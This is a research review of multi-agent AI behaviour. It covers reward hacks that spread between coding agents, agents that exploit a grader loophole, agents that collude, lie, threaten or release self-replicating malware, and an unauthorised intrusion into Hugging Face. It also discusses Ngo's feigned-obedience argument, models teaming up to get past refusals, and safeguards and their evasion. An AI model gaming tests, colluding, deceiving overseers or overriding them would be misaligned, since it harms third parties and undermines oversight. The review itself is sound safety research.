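
### When training produces the first cheat

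Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, started from agents that had learned to cheat. They first trained small open models on documents about how coding tests work, and then rewarded them for passing tests with known loopholes. Some learned to end the program before a failed test could register. Others added a configuration file that made failed tests appear as passes. Hu and colleagues then gave other models programs by these agents as examples, always from different tasks. After reading ten examples, the other models used the same kind of trick in these shares of their own programs:

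| Model | Examples from the agent that used the configuration file | Examples from the agent that used the early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% |

Hu and colleagues think the configuration file spread more because it looks like an ordinary part of a test setup, whereas an early exit has no obvious connection with the task. When GPT-5.5 could revise its code after failing, it also used a trick in up to a quarter of the cases that had failed at first, and in slightly more when the examples came from a later agent in a chain.

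In these chains, each agent learned from the passing programs of the one before. Whether the cheating grows or dies out depends on how many honest programs also pass. Let x be the share of hacked programs among those that pass, and suppose each agent reads k of them. If x is small, the chance that one of the k is hacked is about kx. Let θ be the probability that an agent then produces a hack of its own, and u the probability that it solves the task honestly without having seen a hack. The next agent's passing programs will contain about kxθ hacks for every u honest solutions, so the share of hacks changes by a factor of

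R = kθ/u

If k = 5 and θ = 0.02, R is 0.2 on a task that agents solve half the time, so hacks die out, but R is 2 on a task that they solve only 5% of the time, so hacks spread. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents on hard tasks, the early exit did become more common after the original source was gone. The programs also gained more comments justifying it, and the comments became more persuasive.

A separate agent that reviewed the code blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the program had passed its tests. This is somewhat similar to how the "accepted" label misled Vaid's agents.

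### Agents that object

In *Import AI 472*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, Clark describes a Google DeepMind study in which a cheat arose among 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro without anyone planting it. The agents worked on 71 mathematics problems under instructions that forbade cheating. They had a public message board and private messages, and every successful proof went into a library that all of them could read.

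After 57 minutes they had solved 37 problems. One agent then found that it could redefine notation inside its own submission so that the automatic grader accepted a trivial proof. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34 problems. The researchers sorted the agents by what they did:

- 9% used the trick without hesitation.
- 5% hesitated at first and then used it.
- 24% refused and tried to alert others.
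- 62% never noticed it.

Fourteen of the 38 agents that knew of the trick used it. Some had seen false proofs enter the library and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Others had lost honest work when a false proof removed the problem from the pool. The objectors filed bug reports, posted protests and in one case went on strike. But nobody read the reports as they came in, and the agents could not remove false proofs from the library. Since a problem needed only one accepted submission, a small minority was enough to spoil the result. This was a single run with no comparison group, so it cannot show how often such a trick would appear or whether stronger tools would have stopped it.

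*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups on 12 tasks in which business success conflicted with ethical behaviour. Ten were consulting projects, such as raising a bank's profits, and two were software projects. The agents had no cheat to copy, but with Claude Opus 4.1, groups still produced proposals that scored higher on business value and lower on ethics than those from single agents. People who rated 74 of the consulting proposals without knowing their origin gave single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 and groups 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap.

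Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why. A manager usually divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole task. Some agents with broader jobs raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped including them in the conversation. In one software project, an agent approved a colleague's strategy for promoting misinformation although its own design had been more balanced. These explanations come from reading transcripts, and the study did not test each cause separately.

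### Why the results differ

The most favourable evidence about peer influence comes from *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026). It used seven software repair tasks, each with a test that no correct repair could pass, and forbade agents to change the tests. Some agents read that another agent had changed the test and had either gone unpunished or had the change reversed. In 104 such trials with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, no agent changed a protected test.

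Vaid's results also include GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often after seeing an accepted cheat, so a difference between models cannot be the whole explanation. Another difference is that Zhang's agents read a sentence about what a peer had done, while Vaid's saw finished code that had passed. Changing a protected file is also a more obvious violation than adding a special case to one's own program. Some of Zhang's agents were told that a peer's behaviour is not permission, but those who weren't told this did not change the tests either. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounts for only 33 of Zhang's 104 trials, and no violations in 33 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

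Apparent permission did have an effect in Zhang's experiment, where agents changed the test in 3 of 52 trials when a forged message claimed that a person in charge had authorised it. This fits Vaid's finding about labels, since in both cases the signal seems to come from someone who decides what is acceptable.

Zhang also let groups of three agents share a message board. When one agent reported that a test was contradictory, the others usually checked the code before they agreed, and some posted reminders not to touch the tests. Groups of three different models found the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for groups of three copies of Sol. But no agent on the board had cheated or argued for cheating, so the reminders repeated a rule that everyone was already following. That is easier than enforcing the rule against a teammate whose cheat has worked, which was the problem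 the objectors faced in the mathematics study.

The studies also differ on which models are most easily influenced. Claude Opus 4.7 copied tricks far more than GPT-5.5 in Hu and colleagues' tests, while in Vaid's the OpenAI models copied and Claude Opus 5.5 did not. Differences between Claude versions may be part of the reason, since Opus 5 already copied the configuration file much less than Opus 4.7 did. Shen and colleagues found a similar change between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5. With the newer model, the ethics gap between groups and single agents almost disappeared in the consulting tasks and a hospital treatment task, but remained as large as before in a news recommendation task.

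## Records of AI agents sharing knowledge outside the laboratory

In the experiments on cheating and naming games, researchers decided what each agent could read. There are a few records of agents sharing knowledge without anyone having arranged it. The fullest record comes from some small German wikis, where thousands of AI agents left notes between 24 May and 22 June 2026. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) used this record to measure how closely agents followed the writing they could see.

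The agents were OpenAI models taking a timed test. Each had to find a number on a public statistics site, wait ten to ninety minutes, and then answer a variation of the question, and so on for five or six rounds. Many agents received the same task at about the same time, so an agent in round four could write down the questions and its answers for one still in round two. A typical agent was active for about two hours and remembered nothing afterwards. The wiki pages typically lasted about fifteen days before the moderator deleted them, so later agents could read what earlier ones had left, as in Hutchins and Hazlehurst's simulation.

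The public record contains 14,591 revisions of 4,579 pages. The main analysis covers the 1,201 agent names that appear at least once on a page about a test task. Most of the other names belonged to agents that only posted links, including 753 that appeared on a single evening. De Marzo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with every agent name.

Researchers can also use the record to reconstruct what an agent could have read before it wrote. The wiki had no index, so a newcomer could see only the pages it opened and a list of the latest edits. De Marzo and colleagues compared this material with three choices each agent made.

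### Where to write

In their first edit about a task, 403 agents started a new page and 798 added to an existing one. In 89% of the cases where agents added to a page they had not used before, the page appeared in the last 100 lines of the list of edits.

An agent's chance of choosing a page was close to the page's share of those 100 lines, so a page with 20 lines attracted about a fifth of these choices. De Marzo and colleagues call this proportional copying. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier writers, agents chose a page with ten lines about eight times as often as a page with one. The number of earlier writers mattered much less. Among pages with similar numbers of lines, a few earlier writers roughly doubled a page's chance, and additional writers, up to fifty, made no further difference.

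To see what this habit alone would produce, De Marzo and colleagues simulated agents that started a new page 26% of the time, the rate in the record, and otherwise picked one of the last 100 lines at random. Each edit put a page back at the top of the list, which made further edits more likely. A few pages therefore grew large without any agent preferring popular pages:

| Agents that wrote on a page | Share of pages on the wiki | Share of pages in the model |
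|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 21% | 19% |
| At least 10 | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| At least 20 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| At least 40 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that agents picked lines without evaluating the pages. The data do not quite establish this, because a page about a task got most of its edits while many agents were working on that task. A newcomer was likely to have the same task, so the busiest page was often also the most relevant. The model shows that relevance isn't needed to explain the pattern, but agents may still have taken it into account.

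### What to call oneself

The wiki prompted every writer for a username, and the agents built theirs from pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The 1,201 names contain 4,128 pieces, only 256 of them distinct. Again the agents copied roughly in proportion to recent use, so if 20% of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it too. Earlier names had little influence. The names on the page where an agent first wrote predicted its own name better than recent names from the whole wiki did.

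De Marzo and colleagues compared these names with the neutral copying model, in which agents copy at random and occasionally invent something. Each simulated newcomer built a name from three pieces. Each piece had a 93% chance of being copied from one of the last thirty names and a 7% chance of being invented, so about one name in five contained something new.

The model produced 252 different pieces, close to the real 256, and its most popular piece appeared 477 times, compared with 432 in the record. These two matches are weak evidence, because De Marzo and colleagues chose the 7% rate to produce them. The first follows almost automatically, since 7% of the 3,603 pieces in the simulation is 252. The model also reproduced the rest of the distribution, from pieces used by a single agent to pieces used by hundreds, and this match is more informative.

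Even so, a common cause could explain part of the result. "OECD" became a popular piece on 20 June. Some of the test questions came from the OECD, an organisation that publishes economic statistics, so agents working on those questions could have chosen the name independently. De Marzo and colleagues, by contrast, see nothing special about such popular pieces except that somebody used them first.

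### How to word a message

For the third choice, De Marzo and colleagues studied 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a task. They describe the choice between forms A and B with the equation

P = μA + (1 − μA − μB)ρ

P is the probability that an agent writes A, and ρ is A's share of the examples already on the page. If the page has neither A nor B, ρ is A's share of the last thirty uses elsewhere. The floors μA and μB represent the agent's own habits. An agent that sees only B still writes A with probability μA, and one that sees only A still writes B with probability μB.

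Agents that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5% of the time, so let μA be 0.05. Suppose μB is 0.04 and 80% of the examples on the page are "R4". The next agent then writes "R4" with probability 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.8, or about 0.78. If μA and μB were both zero, the probability would be 0.80.

When the majority on the page differed from the majority in recent edits, agents followed the page in 72% of 348 cases. Each page therefore became more consistent, while differences between pages remained. In the record, two uses of a convention were 19 percentage points more likely to match if they were on the same page, compared with 15 points in a simulation based on the equation. De Marzo and colleagues fitted the floors to the same record, but the simulation generated its own sequence of pages and messages. They studied only pairs of forms in which the rarer one made up at least 5% of uses, which excludes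 conventions on which nearly all agents agreed.

### Why early writers have so much influence

Suppose the first three uses on a page are all form A, and the floors for A and B are equal. Later agents follow the equation and read every earlier use on the page. The last column below gives the expected share of A among the page's first 100 uses:

| Kind of convention | Example | Sum of the two floors | Expected share of A |
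|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | "R4" or "#4" | 0.09 | 87% |
| Near-synonyms | "relay" or "bridge" | 0.23 | 73% |
| Typing habits | "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed" | 0.28 | 69% |

With no early writer, the expected share would be 50% in every row. Three messages therefore still affect the page 97 messages later, most of all when the agents have no habit of their own. Early writing on this wiki was especially influential because the population changed so quickly and each new agent knew only what it could read, whereas a group of people usually includes some who remember an older convention. A message also had more influence at quiet times, because it stayed near the top of the list of edits until the next agents arrived.

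When agents copy each option in proportion to how common it is, as in the neutral model, an early lead does not grow on average. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found that agents choosing between opinions in the laboratory followed the majority more strongly than this. Under their S-shaped formula, with a majority-following strength of 2 and no bias toward either opinion, a 60% majority would grow to 69% at the next step instead of staying at 60%. The difference may come from the task, since the wiki agents were choosing names and spellings, not opinions.

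De Marzo and colleagues warn that anyone who can write on a wiki page that agents read could steer those agents without access to the models or their instructions. They infer this from the fitted rule; nobody tested it by planting a convention on the wiki. They also suggest that claims about the right answer would be easy to plant. That is plausible but less certain, because an agent can check a number at its source, while a convention such as the name for round four has no right answer to check.

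### What the wiki record leaves open

The record is hard to interpret mainly because agents on the same page usually shared a task as well as an underlying model. They might all have written "1,234" instead of "1234" because the statistics site did. Such common causes would make copying look stronger than it was. They are less likely to explain "R4" and "#4", since both forms were coined on the wiki.

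De Marzo and colleagues also point out that we know only what the agents could have read, not what they did read. A name doesn't always correspond to one agent, because an agent could change its name and several could use the same generic one. The researchers argue that renaming can only make copying look weaker, because their tests use each name's first choice and would count a renamed agent as a newcomer.

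*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the collusion.wiki report that first published the record, gives further reasons for caution. The record includes only what the agents wrote, because their private reasoning belongs to OpenAI. Some short edits are also missing because they no longer exist. The report leaves open whether the task was part of training or testing. In testing, whatever an agent learned from a note would have disappeared at the end of its session. In training, the notes could also have changed the parameters of later models if copied answers earned reward.

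The same data can easily produce a false finding of coordination, as Murtuza (2026) found in his first attempt at the analysis in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*. He counted how often two edits made to the same page within a day of each other came from different agents, then shuffled the agents' names to see how often this would happen by chance. His program had already removed every pair by the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents, which at first looked like overwhelming evidence of coordination.

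After he corrected this, 88.6% of 27,162 pairs came from different agents, slightly less than chance would produce. Agents tended to make several edits in a row to a page they were already using. This doesn't contradict the evidence that they shared answers, because an agent can read another's note and then make five edits of its own. Murtuza also found vocabulary typical of messages between agents, such as "relay" and "cohort", in 31.6% of revisions. His first search, for ordinary words such as "message" and "reply", had found only 33 of more than 13,000 revisions.

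Neither analysis measured whether the notes improved anyone's score, or whether later notes were more useful than earlier ones. The wiki is therefore good evidence of cultural transmission, but not of cultural accumulation.

### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a site for AI agents only, opened in January 2026. Its purpose was conversation, whereas the wiki agents wrote to one another to pass a test. Like Reddit, it lets members post in communities, comment and vote. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed the site's first eight months, when 184,909 active agents wrote almost 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments.

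Many of the patterns on Moltbook resembled those on sites for people. A few posts and communities attracted most of the activity, and a post ten hours old received new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a post one hour old. However, a discussion with ten times as many comments gets only about six times as many upvotes on Moltbook, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. Discussions also grew wider instead of deeper, since most new comments replied to the original post or to a comment close to it.

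These similarities reveal little about whether agents learn from one another. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), a study of the site's first three and a half days, found similar regularities and notes that they can arise in many kinds of network. Spam is another problem. De Marzo and colleagues excluded 0.8% of posts because automated accounts had flooded them with comments. Those posts held about half of all the comments the researchers had stored.

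It is also unclear how much of Moltbook was the work of agents. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate agents that acted on their own from those that people had prompted. Moltbook agents normally wake at fixed intervals, often every four hours, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Regular gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a ratio of about 0.2, while irregular gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3.

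Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. He also traced six topics that attracted wide attention, including a new religion and claims of consciousness, to the first accounts that posted about them. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous.

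After the site closed for 44 hours, every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing. This suggests that agents with irregular timing had more attentive owners, but it does not prove that those owners prompted particular posts. An agent could also post irregularly because it found more to respond to on some days than on others.

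Regular timing doesn't prove that an agent is independent either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the files that determine an agent's beliefs, style and topics, so an agent may post on schedule for months and still express opinions its owner gave it.

*Form Without Function* (2026) distinguishes some of these influences by comparing agents' behavior before and after the site changed its instructions. The amount of posting and spam changed, so the study attributes these to the instructions. It attributes the agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary, which stayed the same, to the underlying models. Neither explanation requires agents to learn from each other. The study also found that agents hardly ever argued and rarely returned one another's attention.

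Moltbook is thus a much larger record than the wiki but weaker evidence of mutual training. It also lacks a good comparison with people, which *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how agents there wrote about identity, describes as its most important gap, since people discussing AI news might produce the same patterns. The most active account published 6,384 posts in fifteen days, or about one every three and a half minutes.

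### Observation and experiment

The wiki shows that agents will make and use a shared record over several weeks without anyone suggesting it. Laboratory experiments cannot easily establish this, because the researcher usually supplies the shared file or message board. But Vaid could decide at random which agents saw a cheat, whereas the wiki has no control group, so there is no way to know what the agents would have written in June 2026 if the pages had been blank. Agents that found the wiki and chose not to use it left no trace, so the record cannot be used to estimate what proportion of agents would take part.

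A company can see more than outsiders can, including its agents' written reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns that contributed, one of which was agents adopting goals from one another. OpenAI also believes that unplanned communication between agents began as a generalisation from multi-agent training, in which agents learn to work together on a shared task. This explanation is reasonable, but testing it would require comparing these models with a similar model that had no such training.

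Few records of this kind are public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only after Reuters had revealed it. Later that month, OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Volunteers searching for other traces have linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds are a handful of posts, many lack independent confirmation, and the volunteers have not been able to trace most of the new sites to a company. The known cases come from websites that kept logs and had somebody look at them, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents share knowledge this way.

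## Arguments about the goals such training produces, and proposed safeguards

OpenAI's explanation for its agents' unplanned communication implies that agents can carry habits from multi-agent training into situations where nobody wants those habits. In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raised a more serious version of this worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do. He argued that agents that train together in a rich simulated world may acquire motives that nobody chose, and that later training may hide these motives without removing them.

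### From useful behaviour to lasting motives

Ngo starts from the difficulty of designing enough training tasks by hand. Self-play solves this problem in Go, and he thinks researchers may extend it to many agents in large simulated worlds, along the lines of Leibo and colleagues' autocurricula. He thinks human evolution suggests that this could produce general intelligence.

His next premise is that the designer's reward will have little to do with the most important things the agents learn. Suppose agents compete for virtual food and earn reward for gathering it. To get more, they might work out the physics of their world, invent a way to communicate or form coalitions. Designers would care far more about these skills than about the food, but it is much easier to count food than to recognise a new skill and reward it. Most of the pressure on the agents would therefore come from one another.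 Methods for rewarding good behaviour would be hard to apply, because it is unclear what counts as good behaviour in an invented world.

Some behaviour is rewarded in almost any such world, and Ngo's main examples are gathering resources and building coalitions. After a very long period of reinforcement, agents may come to want these things for their own sake. Nick Bostrom had already argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek resources. His argument applies to an agent that already has a goal, while Ngo's is about how an agent gets its goals.

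The last premise is that training for real jobs will be short by comparison. If developers train an agent that wants resources to run a company without hoarding any for itself, it could lose the desire or infer that the best way to get resources is to act obedient until it has more power. Either way, it would look like a good chief executive. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one extra inference, while the first requires removing a goal that earlier training reinforced for a long time.

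The evidence supports some of these premises better than others. Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek agents show that rivals can teach skills that the designer never scored. But those skills showed little sign of carrying over to other settings, and a lasting desire for resources would have to carry over. The claim about short training rests mostly on an analogy with human drives, and nobody has shown that training favours whichever change takes fewer inferences. Askin and colleagues reversed most of their students' misalignment with further training, but an agent pretending to obey would have given the same test results.

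### Teaching obedience early

Ngo's remedy is to train obedience during the long first phase. People would give instructions inside the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, so that no other behaviour reliably earns the reward. They should also very clearly come from humans. Ngo thinks evolution never gave people a direct desire to spread their genes because the idea was too abstract, and he hopes direct instructions would avoid a similar failure.

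A commenter on the essay objected that agents which already want to survive and gather resources might learn obedience only as a means to those goals. They need only infer that following instructions helps with both, which is the same shortcut as in the chief executive example. Ngo agreed that this was a concern but expected timing to make a large difference, since obedience training might start 20% of the way through the training process and training for a particular job at 99%. He also pointed out that trainers can choose instructions that oppose the agents' early motives, which is much harder to arrange in a real job.

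The point about timing is plausible, though the percentages are only illustrations. Opposing the agents' motives may help less than Ngo hopes. Suppose an agent must throw away 10 units of food or lose 50 as a penalty. An agent that values obedience will throw the food away, but so will one that cares only about food. The two would behave differently only if they expected to escape the penalty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes tests of this kind, in which an agent seems to have an unobserved chance to betray others.

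Another commenter described a problem that arises only with several agents. If all the agents obey a voice from the sky, one of them can climb a tree and shout "bring food". The others then learn to distrust any instruction that does not match the exact format of human instructions, so their obedience becomes narrower. In the introduction to the series, *Shaping safer goals*, Ngo calls all its proposals speculative and expresses no confidence in any of them.

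### How present training differs

Ngo thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, came closer to his picture than any other system at the time. The model had a long general training phase followed by a short period of adaptation. He was unsure whether it made sense to say that GPT-3 had motives.

The resemblance is mainly in the schedule. In the long phase, a language model learns to predict text, and it gains nothing by holding resources or winning allies. It can also understand an instruction before anyone rewards it for obeying, which probably makes obedience easier to teach than it would be in Ngo's simulated world. But Hammond and colleagues warn that models may pick up vengefulness from human text, or the common mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss.

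Companies have begun to include other agents in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Anderson (2026) gives an example from Anthropic in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8.

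This supports Ngo's premise that competition can teach unwanted dispositions. It does not test his claim about a short period of later training, because Anthropic left out the cause of the dispositions instead of trying to correct them afterwards.

Competition is especially likely to have this effect when agents earn reward for doing better than others. Suppose an action loses an agent 1 point and its rival 3. An agent that maximises its own points will avoid the action, but one that maximises its lead will take it, because its lead grows by 2. Hammond and colleagues list spite among the dispositions that such selection might favour, and they treat the difference between the two kinds of reward as an open question for experiments.

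### The case for learning together

Interaction can also teach agents to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues suggest a sequence of training worlds that reward increasingly complex cooperation, since agents cannot learn the harder forms without the simpler ones. Agents trained by Weis and colleagues and by Vinitsky and colleagues learned to cooperate without a built-in rule telling them to, which supports the general idea. But the researchers chose the games and rewards, so the results show that suitable conditions can produce cooperation, not that agents will usually find it by themselves.

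Cooperation between agents can also work against the people in charge. OpenAI believes that training agents to assist a coordinating agent made them more likely to defer to other agents. During the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one agent wrote "peers doing it" in its reasoning to justify continuing. Members of a coalition of the kind Ngo describes would also cooperate with one another.

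Anderson warns that training against one failure can encourage another. Agents that resist bad influence from their peers may also resist correction by people. Agents rewarded for their individual contributions may claim too much credit or hide their work so that others cannot copy it. In one Anthropic experiment, agents with instructions to convert a shared codebase to different programming languages tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware.

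### Safe alone, unsafe together

Safety tests usually examine one agent at a time. Hammond and colleagues argue that such tests can miss problems that appear only in groups, even if every agent faithfully serves its owner.

Agents can combine their abilities to complete harmful tasks that each would usually fail at alone. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Jones and others that paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that did not. The capable model did difficult but harmless-looking parts of the work, and the weaker one did the rest. On a task that involved producing vulnerable code, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the pair succeeded 43%. A hacking group later split up a real espionage campaign in a similar way, giving Claude agents subtasks that looked harmless.

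Agents can also give one another reasons to ignore their overseer. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that agents that would each defer to a person when alone may not do so together. An agent in their model can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. The person knows the action's true value u but makes mistakes, and approves it with probability

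eᵘ / (eᵘ + 1)

An action worth 1 therefore gets approval only 73% of the time. If the agent's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, waiting is its best choice when the mean is between −0.5 and 0.5.

In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign under the same marketing manager. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, so either agent would wait if the other were switched off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. The agents then expect these results:

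| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 expects | Agent 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Acts | Waits | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Waits | Acts | −0.18 | 0.39 |
| Acts | Acts | −0.10 | 0.10 |

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 does slightly better by acting, because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 does better by acting as well. Both therefore override the manager, although each would expect a better result if both waited.

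This cannot happen if the values of the two actions add up, because the other agent's contribution is then the same whatever an agent does and cancels out of the comparison. But a small interaction between the actions can make it happen. If running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign expects it to contribute 0.55 when the other agent acts, which is above the limit of 0.5.

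The proof shows that the problem can occur, not how often it does. Agrawal and colleagues' agents cannot communicate, and in the advertising example they hold opposite opinions that never change. Much of the incentive to override the manager comes from the manager's mistakes. If the manager were perfectly rational and the agents were certain of every value, waiting would never be worse than acting.

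Copies of a model may also fail together, because a planted message or a misleading feature of a website that many agents use could affect all of them at once. Anderson therefore thinks people should worry about large groups of agents suddenly misbehaving, even if none of them has a lasting bad goal. He also expects groups that escape control to have more ambitious goals than most single agents, because an agent with a large goal has more need to recruit others.

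The Hugging Face intrusion is mixed evidence for this view. The agents shared exploits and encouraged one another, but they kept to the modest goal of obtaining the answers to their test. They probably would not have found the shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have strengthened the misbehaviour without starting it. OpenAI had also turned off monitoring for these tests and used models with weaker safeguards against hacking. Groups are not always more capable than single agents. In an Anthropic comparison, coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as single agents that processed the same amount of text.

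### Comparing the safeguards

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, recommend four layers of protection for large groups of agents: rules for how agents trade and interact, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Two checks that each miss 10% of problems will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development. The main proposals compare as follows:

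| Safeguard | What it targets | Main cost | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced rules | Incentives to misbehave | Monitoring and wrongful penalties | A controlled experiment in a simulated market |
| Mixing different models | Shared mistakes | More systems to maintain | Partial tests with mixed results |
| Checking shared records | Bad advice that others may copy | Delay and loss of good entries | Tests of AI reviewers on small tasks |
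| Tracing training data | Traits inherited from other models | Record-keeping and disclosure | Indirect evidence only |
| Limiting contact between agents | Spread of plans and tricks | Less useful agents | No test of a complete system |

### Rules with consequences

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested enforced rules in a simulated market. Two language model agents ran firms that sold the same two goods. In each round, they chose how much of each to produce, and a good's price fell as total output rose. The firms could raise their profits by dividing the market so that each dominated one good.

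The researchers measured concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares. An even split between two firms gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and a 95–5 split gives about 0.9. They compared such measures with the competitive outcome and rated collusion from none to severe. If competition would produce an even split, a 95–5 split counts as severe collusion.

The market ran 90 times under each of three conditions. Without rules, 71% of runs ended in strong or severe collusion. With a ban written into the agents' instructions, 69% did. In the third condition, a program watched the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm. Agents could earn credits by returning to competition. Strong or severe collusion fell to 24% of runs, and severe collusion alone fell from 50% without rules to 5.6%.

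This is good evidence that penalties can change behaviour that a written ban does not, at least where a program can measure the violation. But the detector used much the same measures of concentration and specialisation as the final score, so the agents may have learned to avoid those signs while keeping prices high in some other way. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they recommend hiding some of the conditions that trigger a response. This advice is in tension with Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' method, which showed agents their status and how to recover from a penalty, since an agent can adjust more easily to a rule it knows.

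Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026) that researchers should evaluate models together with the rules they operate under. They stress that penalties should be proportionate and reversible, and do not simply call for more punishment. Their experiments are still under way. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) supports the general point with a small market experiment in which the rules of trade changed the results across four model families.

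Enforcement also gives power to whoever controls it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over the central systems and use them for their own ends. If safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, owners who skip the checks gain an advantage unless customers will pay more for certified agents.

### Different models and better records

Mixing models should reduce mistakes that come from a shared origin. Anderson recommends that a monitor come from a different model family than the agents it watches. Zhang's mixed groups did somewhat better than groups of identical agents, and hidden traits usually pass less easily between different models. But cheats that any capable model can read, like those in Hu and colleagues' tests, still spread between models from different companies.

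Mixing models did not prevent collusion in the simulated market either. Half of the 90 runs without rules paired two different models, and strong or severe collusion appeared in 64 of the 90. Even if all 45 identical pairs colluded to that degree, at least 19 of the 45 mixed pairs must have done so too, so different models can respond to the same incentive in the same way.

Vaid's cheats spread through shared records, so one proposed safeguard is to check those records. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes holding doubtful contributions in a review queue and gradually restricting agents that keep causing trouble. It relies on containment as well as deterrence, because an agent that forgets everything between sessions will not remember a penalty. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest charging agents for adding redundant entries to a shared database, since clutter makes useful information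 harder to find.

The drawbacks of review depend on the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 notes are bad, and a reviewer catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 4% of the good ones. It blocks 45 bad notes and 38 good ones, and lets five bad notes through. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tested two models as reviewers with the power to change another agent's decision, and found that they could correct wrong decisions but could also make correct ones wrong. Giving reviewers an explicit list of permitted actions eliminated one model's harmful changes, but that model then also declined to make useful corrections.

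A reviewer also needs to be independent of the agents it checks. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, found that agents tried to corrupt checks that relied on records they controlled. It adds that checking facts cannot help when an agent does something it knows is forbidden.

Some traits pass between models through data in which a reviewer would find no sign of them, as when lists of numbers passed on a love of owls. Tracing where training data came from could help, since the student models studied by Askin and colleagues got their misalignment mainly from the teacher. A developer with good records could discard everything a faulty model had produced. Tomašev and colleagues suggest logs in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that an altered entry would no longer match the fingerprint stored in the next.

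Such a log can show that nobody has altered an entry, but not that the entry was true. Text from the open web often has no record of its origin, and companies may not want to reveal which models they trained on. Tracing also helps only after someone finds that a particular model is faulty. Anderson expects accounts of the recent incidents to end up in future training data, where they might slightly strengthen agents' tendency to form such groups.

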